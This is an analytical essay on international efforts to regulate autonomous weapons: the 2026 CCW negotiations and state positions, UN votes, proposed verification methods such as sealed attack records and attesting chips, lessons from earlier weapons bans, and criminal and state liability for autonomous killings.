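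Russia holds that existing law is enough. In a 2024 working paper, summarised in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia's case against new law has some force against a total ban. Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so a total ban would affect only weapons that an army could use lawfully, perhaps including some that would spare civilians. The case is weaker against limits on the time and area of a weapon's use, because states that agree that the law applies still disagree about when an attack begins and what the person who launches it must know, and a treaty could settle such points.

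The United States prefers voluntary norms. Governments can revise guidelines more easily than a treaty when the technology changes, and states that would never ratify a treaty may accept guidelines. Both points are fair, but they do not explain why the United States asked in November for five more years to discuss guidelines, which ought to be quicker to write than a treaty. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, says that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

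### The proposals for November

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what should follow the expert group's report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had made the most ambitious proposal, for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 that would end with a draft protocol. Stop Killer Robots wanted the same one-year deadline, and the ICRC asked for binding rules within a year.

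Løvold reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) that Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, offered a slower version, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by 2028. A clear majority backed this proposal early in the week.

Other governments wanted a looser agreement. France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany for an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel, like the United States, resisted binding rules, according to Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026).

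Counts of the treaty's supporters vary because they measure different things. Jurist cites a tally by Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Automated Decision Research, which monitors states' positions, lists 130 supporters, more than the number of parties to the CCW. In October, 163 states voted at the United Nations for negotiations on "an instrument", wording that a government can support even if it wants only guidelines. About a hundred is probably the best estimate of how many states would back a treaty in the CCW.

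### Russia's objections and the last night

Before the conference, on 12 and 13 November, two annual meetings on existing CCW protocols ended without an agenda because Russia would not approve one unless the other states restricted when observers could speak. Observers include the European Union, which had often used its time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and to make only "non-politicised" remarks, and it wanted the whole segment stopped if any state complained. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States and Russia are the two main opponents of a treaty, but the United States also objected to Russia's conditions.

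On Monday 16 November Russia blocked the agenda of the review conference. The other states got round this by holding informal talks behind closed doors, without the observers. Several states that have not joined the CCW were also shut out, and on the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair in protest. Diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia was filibustering, while the Americans were looking for wording everyone could accept. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which found no Russian response in the newspaper's report.

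Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) follows the draft decision as it changed.

| When | What the draft offered |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiation of a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiation of a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law and add rules "where appropriate" |
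| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiation of an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

By the early hours, supporters of a treaty had already given up the guarantee that the result would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the pro-treaty states softened their position because they feared leaving with nothing.

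Under the final decision, the expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The parties will choose between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework once the drafting is done.

### Progress or collapse?

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument, while the new one covers the instrument itself and sets a date for it. Every party, including Russia and the United States, has accepted this change. The United States had requested five years of talks but got two.

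The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the outcome "an empty agreement", and the *Guardian* reported that the talks had collapsed. These critics compared the result with what the majority had wanted on Monday, while the Swiss compared it with the 2023 mandate.

The critics have the better case if the aim is binding law. A state that opposes a binding law can object to each sentence of the draft over the next two years, and can then object to making the finished text a protocol. The decision does not commit anyone to any prohibition. It could still produce guidelines with more useful detail on time limits and supervision than the eleven principles contain.

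### What China supports

China's position is narrower than its support for a ban makes it sound. In 2018 it backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A 2022 Chinese working paper divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and proposed to prohibit the second group. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features:

- it is lethal;
- no person intervenes or has control at any point in its task;
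- nobody can stop it after it starts;
- it kills regardless of conditions and targets;
- it learns by itself and can develop beyond what people expect.

If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, an off switch is enough to make it acceptable. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five, so the ban would restrict China very little. It would not cover Merlin, because Merlin attacks only air-defence vehicles, or a sentry gun that its guard can turn off.

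At the November conference, China was among the states that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the *Guardian*. That puts China closer to the majority than the United States or Russia are on whether there should be a treaty. But China could still want the protocol to ban only the weapons in the 2022 paper. The United States said that President Xi Jinping and President Trump had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that same week, though this did not change the American view of a treaty.

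### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block its resolutions, but they are not binding. Its members include states that have not joined the CCW. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
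| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The full Assembly later adopted the first three resolutions with 152, 166 and 164 votes in favour. Support has changed little in four years, but the request has become stronger. The 2023 resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, while the 2026 one called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The most important change in voting came from the United States, which voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 but has voted against since President Trump returned to office. China abstained in 2023.

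### The summits and the political declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on military AI in 2023. The summits cover autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI, such as targeting support, and produce voluntary documents. At the first summit, in The Hague, about 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a short call to action. In Seoul in 2024, 61 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the document, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma.

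The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first summit in February. It revised the declaration that November, dropping a call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The declaration's measures resemble those in Directive 3000.09. It calls for senior officials to oversee the most consequential uses, testers to check that systems work as intended, operators to learn about automation bias, and people to be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain, Israel and Ukraine, but not Russia, China or India.

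The declaration does not forbid any weapon or require a person to approve attacks. It may still help a defence ministry that has no procedure of its own and wants a model. But fewer states are signing the summit documents, and the two largest military spenders have now declined even a non-binding one, which weakens the argument that voluntary rules are the way to keep the great powers involved.

### A treaty without the main military powers

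Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" outside the CCW, modelled on the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Willing states would write the rules by themselves and invite others to join. They could also go through the General Assembly, which adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by majority vote in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that required consensus.

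Such a treaty could be much stronger than anything the CCW is likely to produce. Negotiators would have no reason to drop the ban on weapons that target people, since Russia would not be there to object. The treaty would stop arms companies in member states from making the banned weapons. It could also affect states that did not join. If a NATO member joined, for example, its officers might have to refuse to plan attacks with American autonomous weapons, and the United States would have to account for that in joint operations.

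The treaty would have the least effect where armies are closest to using autonomous weapons. An army whose enemy adopts autonomy does better by adopting it too, as in the payoff table for Ukraine's drone war. This remains true under a treaty the enemy has not joined, so a country that expects to fight Russia has a strong reason to stay out. The states most likely to join are those that face no such enemy, and many of them were not going to build autonomous weapons anyway.

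While states wait for the great powers, armies acquire more weapons that they would have to give up under a treaty. To limit this problem, states could use the two years in the CCW to press for detailed limits on time, area and supervision, which the United States might accept as guidelines, and meanwhile work outside it on a ban on small, cheap weapons that target people. Such a ban would suit a treaty without the great powers better than a ban on all autonomous weapons, because its members would have less to fear from giving up those weapons than from giving up the guns that protect their ships. But Russia, Ukraine, China and the United States make or buy attack drones in very large numbers, and the ban would not close any of their factories unless they joined.

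## Checking and punishing breaches of a ban

A treaty on autonomous weapons would require each army to give up weapons that its enemy might secretly keep. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% have no oversight. New agreements with independent inspection peaked at 17 in the 1990s and then almost stopped.

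*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) explains why autonomous weapons are unusually hard to inspect. The same drone can attack under remote control or by itself, and only the control software differs.

A ban on letting drones choose targets would be harder to check than a ban on a nuclear missile, because no instrument can detect whether a drone has been given that permission. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell them apart with a radiation detector because their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons.

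### One visit to a drone base

A treaty might allow armed drones only if a person approves each attack. Inspectors at a base that has declared 200 quadcopters could count and weigh them, open a few, and note the cameras, antennas and processors. A drone with no receiver would be good evidence of a breach, because it cannot take orders from a pilot. A drone whose processor is too weak to recognise images probably cannot choose targets. But many drones, such as the Ukrainian ones that follow a target the pilot has marked, have both a receiver and a capable processor, and these could be legal or illegal.

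The inspectors then ask for a demonstration. The crew flies a drone towards an old truck, and the drone does not attack until the pilot confirms on the screen. This proves that the drone can wait for a person, but not that it always has to, because the program might skip the confirmation whenever the radio link fails or somebody changes a setting.

Inspectors would learn more by reading the software, but Altmann expects armies to refuse access. The code would show an enemy how the drone recognises targets and copes with jamming. The inspectors' findings would also go out of date quickly. If loading a new version takes five minutes per drone, ten technicians could convert all 200 within 100 minutes of the inspectors leaving.

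Inspectors might learn more at a test range. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) argue in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that powerful autonomous weapons need long testing under autonomous control, which is hard to hide on a large scale. This argument is convincing for a swarm designed to attack warships, but less so for a quadcopter whose maker only has to remove one confirmation step to make it autonomous.

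### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose to check attacks afterwards instead of weapons beforehand. Their scheme works like this:

1. The operator's console records the video the operator saw, the commands, a view of the operator's hands, and the identities of the operator and the commander.
2. Software turns the record into a "hash", a short code that comes out differently if anyone changes even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
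3. A "glass box", so called because its design is public, stores the hash and the time. It also sends the code to a second glass box on the drone, which shows that the two were in contact.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the hashes, while the army keeps the records.
5. Months later the inspectors pick some attacks, at random or because they are suspicious, and ask for the records. They compute each hash again and compare it with the one they hold.

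An army could not respond to an accusation by filming a fake approval, because the hash would not match. The records would also show how long each operator looked at the target, so they could expose approvals given without thought. Checking a sample may be enough. If 1% of the recorded attacks lacked a proper human decision, the chance that 300 randomly chosen records would include at least one of them is

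$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

The calculation covers only attacks that the army recorded. An army that wanted to cheat would send drones without glass boxes and keep no record of their attacks. Inspectors would then have to start from a crater or a wreck and ask for the matching record, and the army could reply that a shell or a mine caused the damage.

Drones that explode on impact would have to send their data to the control station just before the attack, so jamming would leave even an honest army with many incomplete records. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for such weapons still need work. Altmann also expects the extra cost to be negligible, which is plausible for a large aircraft, but a $50 glass box would add a tenth to the price of a $500 quadcopter.

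Anyone who stole the database of hashes could see how many attacks the army had made and when, because each hash comes with a time stamp. Gubrud and Altmann are therefore not quite right that a thief would get only gibberish. The full records would reveal much more, including the quality of the cameras and the crew's tactics, so the inspectors would wait for months before seeing them. In a war that lasts for years, though, an old record may still help the enemy.

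### Limits that an inspector can see

A treaty could instead restrict features that are visible from outside. A ban on all armed drones would be the easiest to check, since inspectors can see bomb bays and weapon mounts. Altmann thinks it is too late for such a ban, because around 40 countries already own armed drones.

A minimum size for armed drones would outlaw the small, cheap weapons that worry Stuart Russell, and inspectors could enforce it by weighing the drones. But it would also outlaw the small piloted drones that both armies in Ukraine depend on, and it would permit a large autonomous bomber. A limit on range has a similar weakness, because it would keep drones away from distant cities but would not restrict their autonomy near the front.

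Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that states could also promise not to build up huge drone fleets, although they acknowledge that civilian drones might be quickly converted to military use. Counting works better for expensive aircraft than for quadcopters. At Ukraine's 2024 rate of production, a count that missed 10% of the year's drones would miss almost 200,000.

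Visits to count drones would also reveal their locations to an enemy. The same worry affected the talks on banning nuclear tests in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that each inspection provided reassurance but also a chance to spy.

### Examining the wreckage

Investigators can also examine drones after they crash. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) proposes searching captured drones for receivers, AI chips, flight logs and stored video. The investigation of the Zaporizhzhia attack relied on this kind of evidence.

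Drones' behaviour in the air can also suggest whether they are autonomous. If hundreds of drones react to an unexpected event within a second or two, they probably don't each have a pilot. Altmann suggests estimating how many operators a swarm would have needed. However, a fleet following preprogrammed routes can look much the same, and Kallenborn points out that few people object to autonomy in navigation.

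Examining captured drones does not require the suspected army's consent, which is a great advantage over inspections and sealed records. It also reveals little that the enemy could not already learn from the drones it holds. But it misses drones that destroy themselves, and encryption may hide the software in the rest. The other side in the war usually holds the wreckage, so outsiders would want an independent laboratory to examine it.

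### Chips that report on themselves

Aarne and Petrie's main proposal is an AI chip with an extra processor that can prove to outsiders how the chip is set up. In a drone, this could be used to show that the software requires a human in the loop. A stricter version would block forbidden software from running. If this worked, outsiders could check for the human-in-the-loop requirement, which the inspectors at the drone base could not do, while the rest of the code stayed secret.

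Aarne and Petrie call this use of their idea speculative. An army could stop reporting at any time, or replace the chip when war broke out. Somebody would also have to turn "a person approves each attack" into a rule a chip can check. The proposal mainly concerns powerful chips in data centres, while many attack drones in Ukraine run on small, cheap ones.

In *Toward Algorithmic Disarmament*, Li, Zhu and Lyu propose regulating a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and its training history. This might suit the large models that armies use for planning. A small program that recognises tanks would be harder to regulate because it fits on a memory card and is as useful to a pilot who approves every attack as it is to a weapon that attacks without approval.

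Fujimoto and Benz think that methods for reading a neural network's inner workings are too immature to give evidence that all experts would accept. They suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control. For now, they recommend confidence-building measures, in which states share information without accepting limits.

### Four earlier bans

| Banned weapon or practice | Military value | How breaches came to light | What followed |
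|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Low | No confirmed use in combat | No breach to punish |
| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Considerable for a defender | Casualties, mine clearers, independent researchers | Protests from other members |
| Chemical weapons (1993) | Low against protected troops, high against everyone else | Victims' symptoms, soil and blood samples | In Syria's case, missile strikes and a lost vote |
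| Sinking merchant ships without warning (1936) | Very high | Survivors and distress calls | Other navies did the same |

The ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, but Gubrud and Altmann list it among the rules that states regularly respect. Armies gave up little by accepting it, because states agreed on it before anyone had used such lasers in war, and it still lets armies dazzle soldiers temporarily or damage an enemy's sensors.

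The ban on chemical weapons has the most elaborate checks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how inspectors visit declared sites, test samples and compare trade records. Any member of the treaty can demand a surprise inspection of another, but no member had done so by 2021, according to a source cited in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that its forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. The United States fired missiles at Syrian bases in 2017, and again in 2018 with Britain and France. Russia used its veto to end one of the investigations, and the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Inspectors could establish what had happened because sarin leaves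 traces in soil and blood, whereas a victim's body would not show whether software had chosen the target.

The 1936 rules required a submarine to put a merchant ship's crew and passengers in a safe place before sinking it, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. A submarine had to surface to do this, and on the surface even a merchant ship with one gun could sink it. Germany accepted the rules that year. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning. Germany denied the attack, and its navy had the submarine's log rewritten. Checking the log against a hash of the original would have exposed the forgery.

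The United States ordered unrestricted submarine attacks on Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the 1936 rules on submarine warfare, but did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the British and American navies had fought in similar ways. The rules failed because obeying them would have meant giving up most of what made submarines useful. Everyone could already see the breaches, so better inspection would not have helped.

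### The states that left

Anti-personnel mines fall between these extremes. Mines slow an attacking army and push it towards places where artillery can hit it. ICDS (2026), a defence institute in Estonia, thinks Russian minefields played a significant role in blunting Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they were leaving the mine treaty. Finland and Poland followed in July and August. Withdrawal takes six months. The last, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). All five gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as their reason. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states had said they wanted to be able to use "every necessary measure" to defend their territory.

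They also had a legal reason to hurry, because a state that is at war when the six months end stays bound until the war is over. Ukraine was already at war, so it was too late to leave this way. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, arguing that nobody could have foreseen the invasion when it joined. ICDS considers this hard to defend, since the treaty exists to restrain the use of mines in war. Switzerland decided to object, according to Counter-IED Report. A monitoring report described by UN News (2025) found signs of new Ukrainian mine use, including mines apparently dropped by drones.

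Lithuania had already left the treaty on cluster munitions in March 2025, the first state to do so, likewise because it wanted every available means of defence against Russia. An analysis on ReliefWeb argues that the withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty were meant more to show resolve than to add a useful weapon, and that mines may harm a country's own citizens more than its enemies. But Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce new mines, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, so they evidently want more than a show of resolve. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020.

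A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have an exit clause similar to the mine treaty's. A country that leaves the mine treaty has to make or buy mines and lay them, which takes time and gives its neighbours some warning, but an army that already has suitable drones might need only a software update to make them autonomous.

### What a war-crimes court must prove

The chair of the Geneva talks told Al-Monitor (2026) that some states want new rules to close what they see as gaps in accountability, because the laws of war place duties on states and people but not on machines. The draft text already says that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Whether a prosecutor could secure a conviction depends mainly on what the accused knew, and is a narrower question than the "responsibility gap" that philosophers discuss.

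To convict, the International Criminal Court (ICC) normally requires proof of both intent and knowledge. For the crime of attacking civilians, prosecutors must show that the commander meant to target them. For a disproportionate attack, they must show that the commander launched it knowing that the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive. Where a crime depends on a result, the accused must have meant to cause that result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. ICC judges have interpreted such knowledge as virtual certainty, so taking a known risk is generally not enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required less and accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians.

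Take the commander who launches a weapon that attacks surrendering troops once in 1,000 missions. A risk of 0.1% is nowhere near certainty, so the ICC would probably not convict. But if a general orders 5,000 launches, the chance of at least one such attack is

$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99.3\%$$

A general may be practically certain that a weapon will attack people who are surrendering, but not know when or where. Courts have not settled whether this knowledge is enough to punish the general.

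Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, if they knew or should have known about them. This is easier to prove, but a subordinate must have committed a crime. If the crew launched the weapon in good faith and the software made the mistake, the crew may not have committed one.

Deliberate misuse is much simpler to punish. Whoever sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded market to kill the people there has the necessary intent, just as if the weapon were a bomb. The Zaporizhzhia case might be similar, if prosecutors could show that an officer knowingly chose a civilian petrol station. The ICC has jurisdiction over war crimes committed in Ukraine, though the officer would have to be taken into custody.

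The Minab school strike would be harder to prosecute. The UN mission found recklessness, which may fall short of the ICC's standard, and neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court. Past practice also gives little reason to expect an American prosecution. In 2015 a US aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, after its crew mistook the building for one held by the Taliban. The Pentagon disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, and said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

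No publicly known war-crimes trial has dealt with a killing by an autonomous weapon. Even the best-documented attacks leave some doubt about whether a pilot was involved, so a prosecutor would first have to prove what the machine did.

### Developers and states

A developer can be guilty of helping to commit a war crime, but the ICC requires that the developer meant to facilitate the crime. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz, because he knew the gas would be used to kill people. A programmer whose software misidentifies a crutch as a rifle has no such knowledge. Gubrud and Altmann want each member state to punish the development of banned weapons under its own law. Prosecutors could then convict an engineer for building the weapon without proving anything about a death.

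The closest thing to a lawsuit over an automated weapon came after the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Relatives of the victims sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis system. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the law does not allow such claims over combat operations.

Iran also brought a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families without admitting legal liability.

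A state's responsibility does not generally depend on anyone's intent. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and must compensate for violations where the case demands it. Since launching a weapon is an act of the armed forces, a software error would not by itself excuse the state. Victims' families may find a claim against the state more useful than a criminal trial, but they can seldom bring one themselves. International courts need the accused state's consent to hear a case, and national courts usually refuse to judge what foreign armed forces did in war.

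### Can a ban work without inspectors?

Supporters of a ban argue that it would change behaviour even if nobody could verify it, because governments dislike the reputation that comes with a forbidden weapon and officers have their own reasons to distrust machines that may hit the wrong people. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann add that with sealed records and routine inspections, no state would find an uncertain military gain worth the risk of being caught.

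Put as a formula, let *a* be the military advantage of breaking the rule, *p* the chance that others find out, *L* what exposure would cost, and *s* the cost that a government's own officers and voters would impose even if no foreigner noticed. Obeying pays when

$$a < p \times L + s$$

Breaking the ban on blinding lasers offered so little advantage that the ban needed little else to hold. Breaches of the rules on submarine warfare were almost certain to be detected, but the advantage of breaking them was enormous and the loss from being caught was small, because a country already fighting for survival has little reputation left to protect with its enemy. Syria's chemical attacks were also easy to detect, but Russia's protection limited what Syria lost by being caught.

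Anti-personnel mines provide the best evidence that stigma can work. The United States never joined the treaty banning them, but the Arms Control Association notes that for decades the country made no new ones and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It supplied some to Ukraine in 2024, and President Trump has since changed the policy. Wan and colleagues believe that the cluster-munition treaty has also damaged the reputation of states that use those weapons. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped production in 2016, citing political and regulatory obstacles to sales. But the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and both sides in that war have used them. Stigma seems to restrain countries that feel safe much more than countries that expect an invasion.

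Self-interest can restrain a state more than concern for its reputation when the enemy can retaliate. Germany had nerve gas in the Second World War but did not use it on the battlefield, probably in part because it feared a reply in kind. The more immediate restraint on using autonomous weapons is that they make mistakes. A commander who thinks a drone may attack friendly troops will keep a pilot without being told to. Better software would remove that reason for keeping a pilot and would also raise *a*, as in the payoff table for Ukraine's drone war.

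Stigma also requires people to know that a banned weapon was used. A mine or a blinding laser leaves injuries that indicate the weapon, but somebody killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as somebody killed by a piloted one. An army that can hide its software from inspectors may therefore escape the stigma as well.
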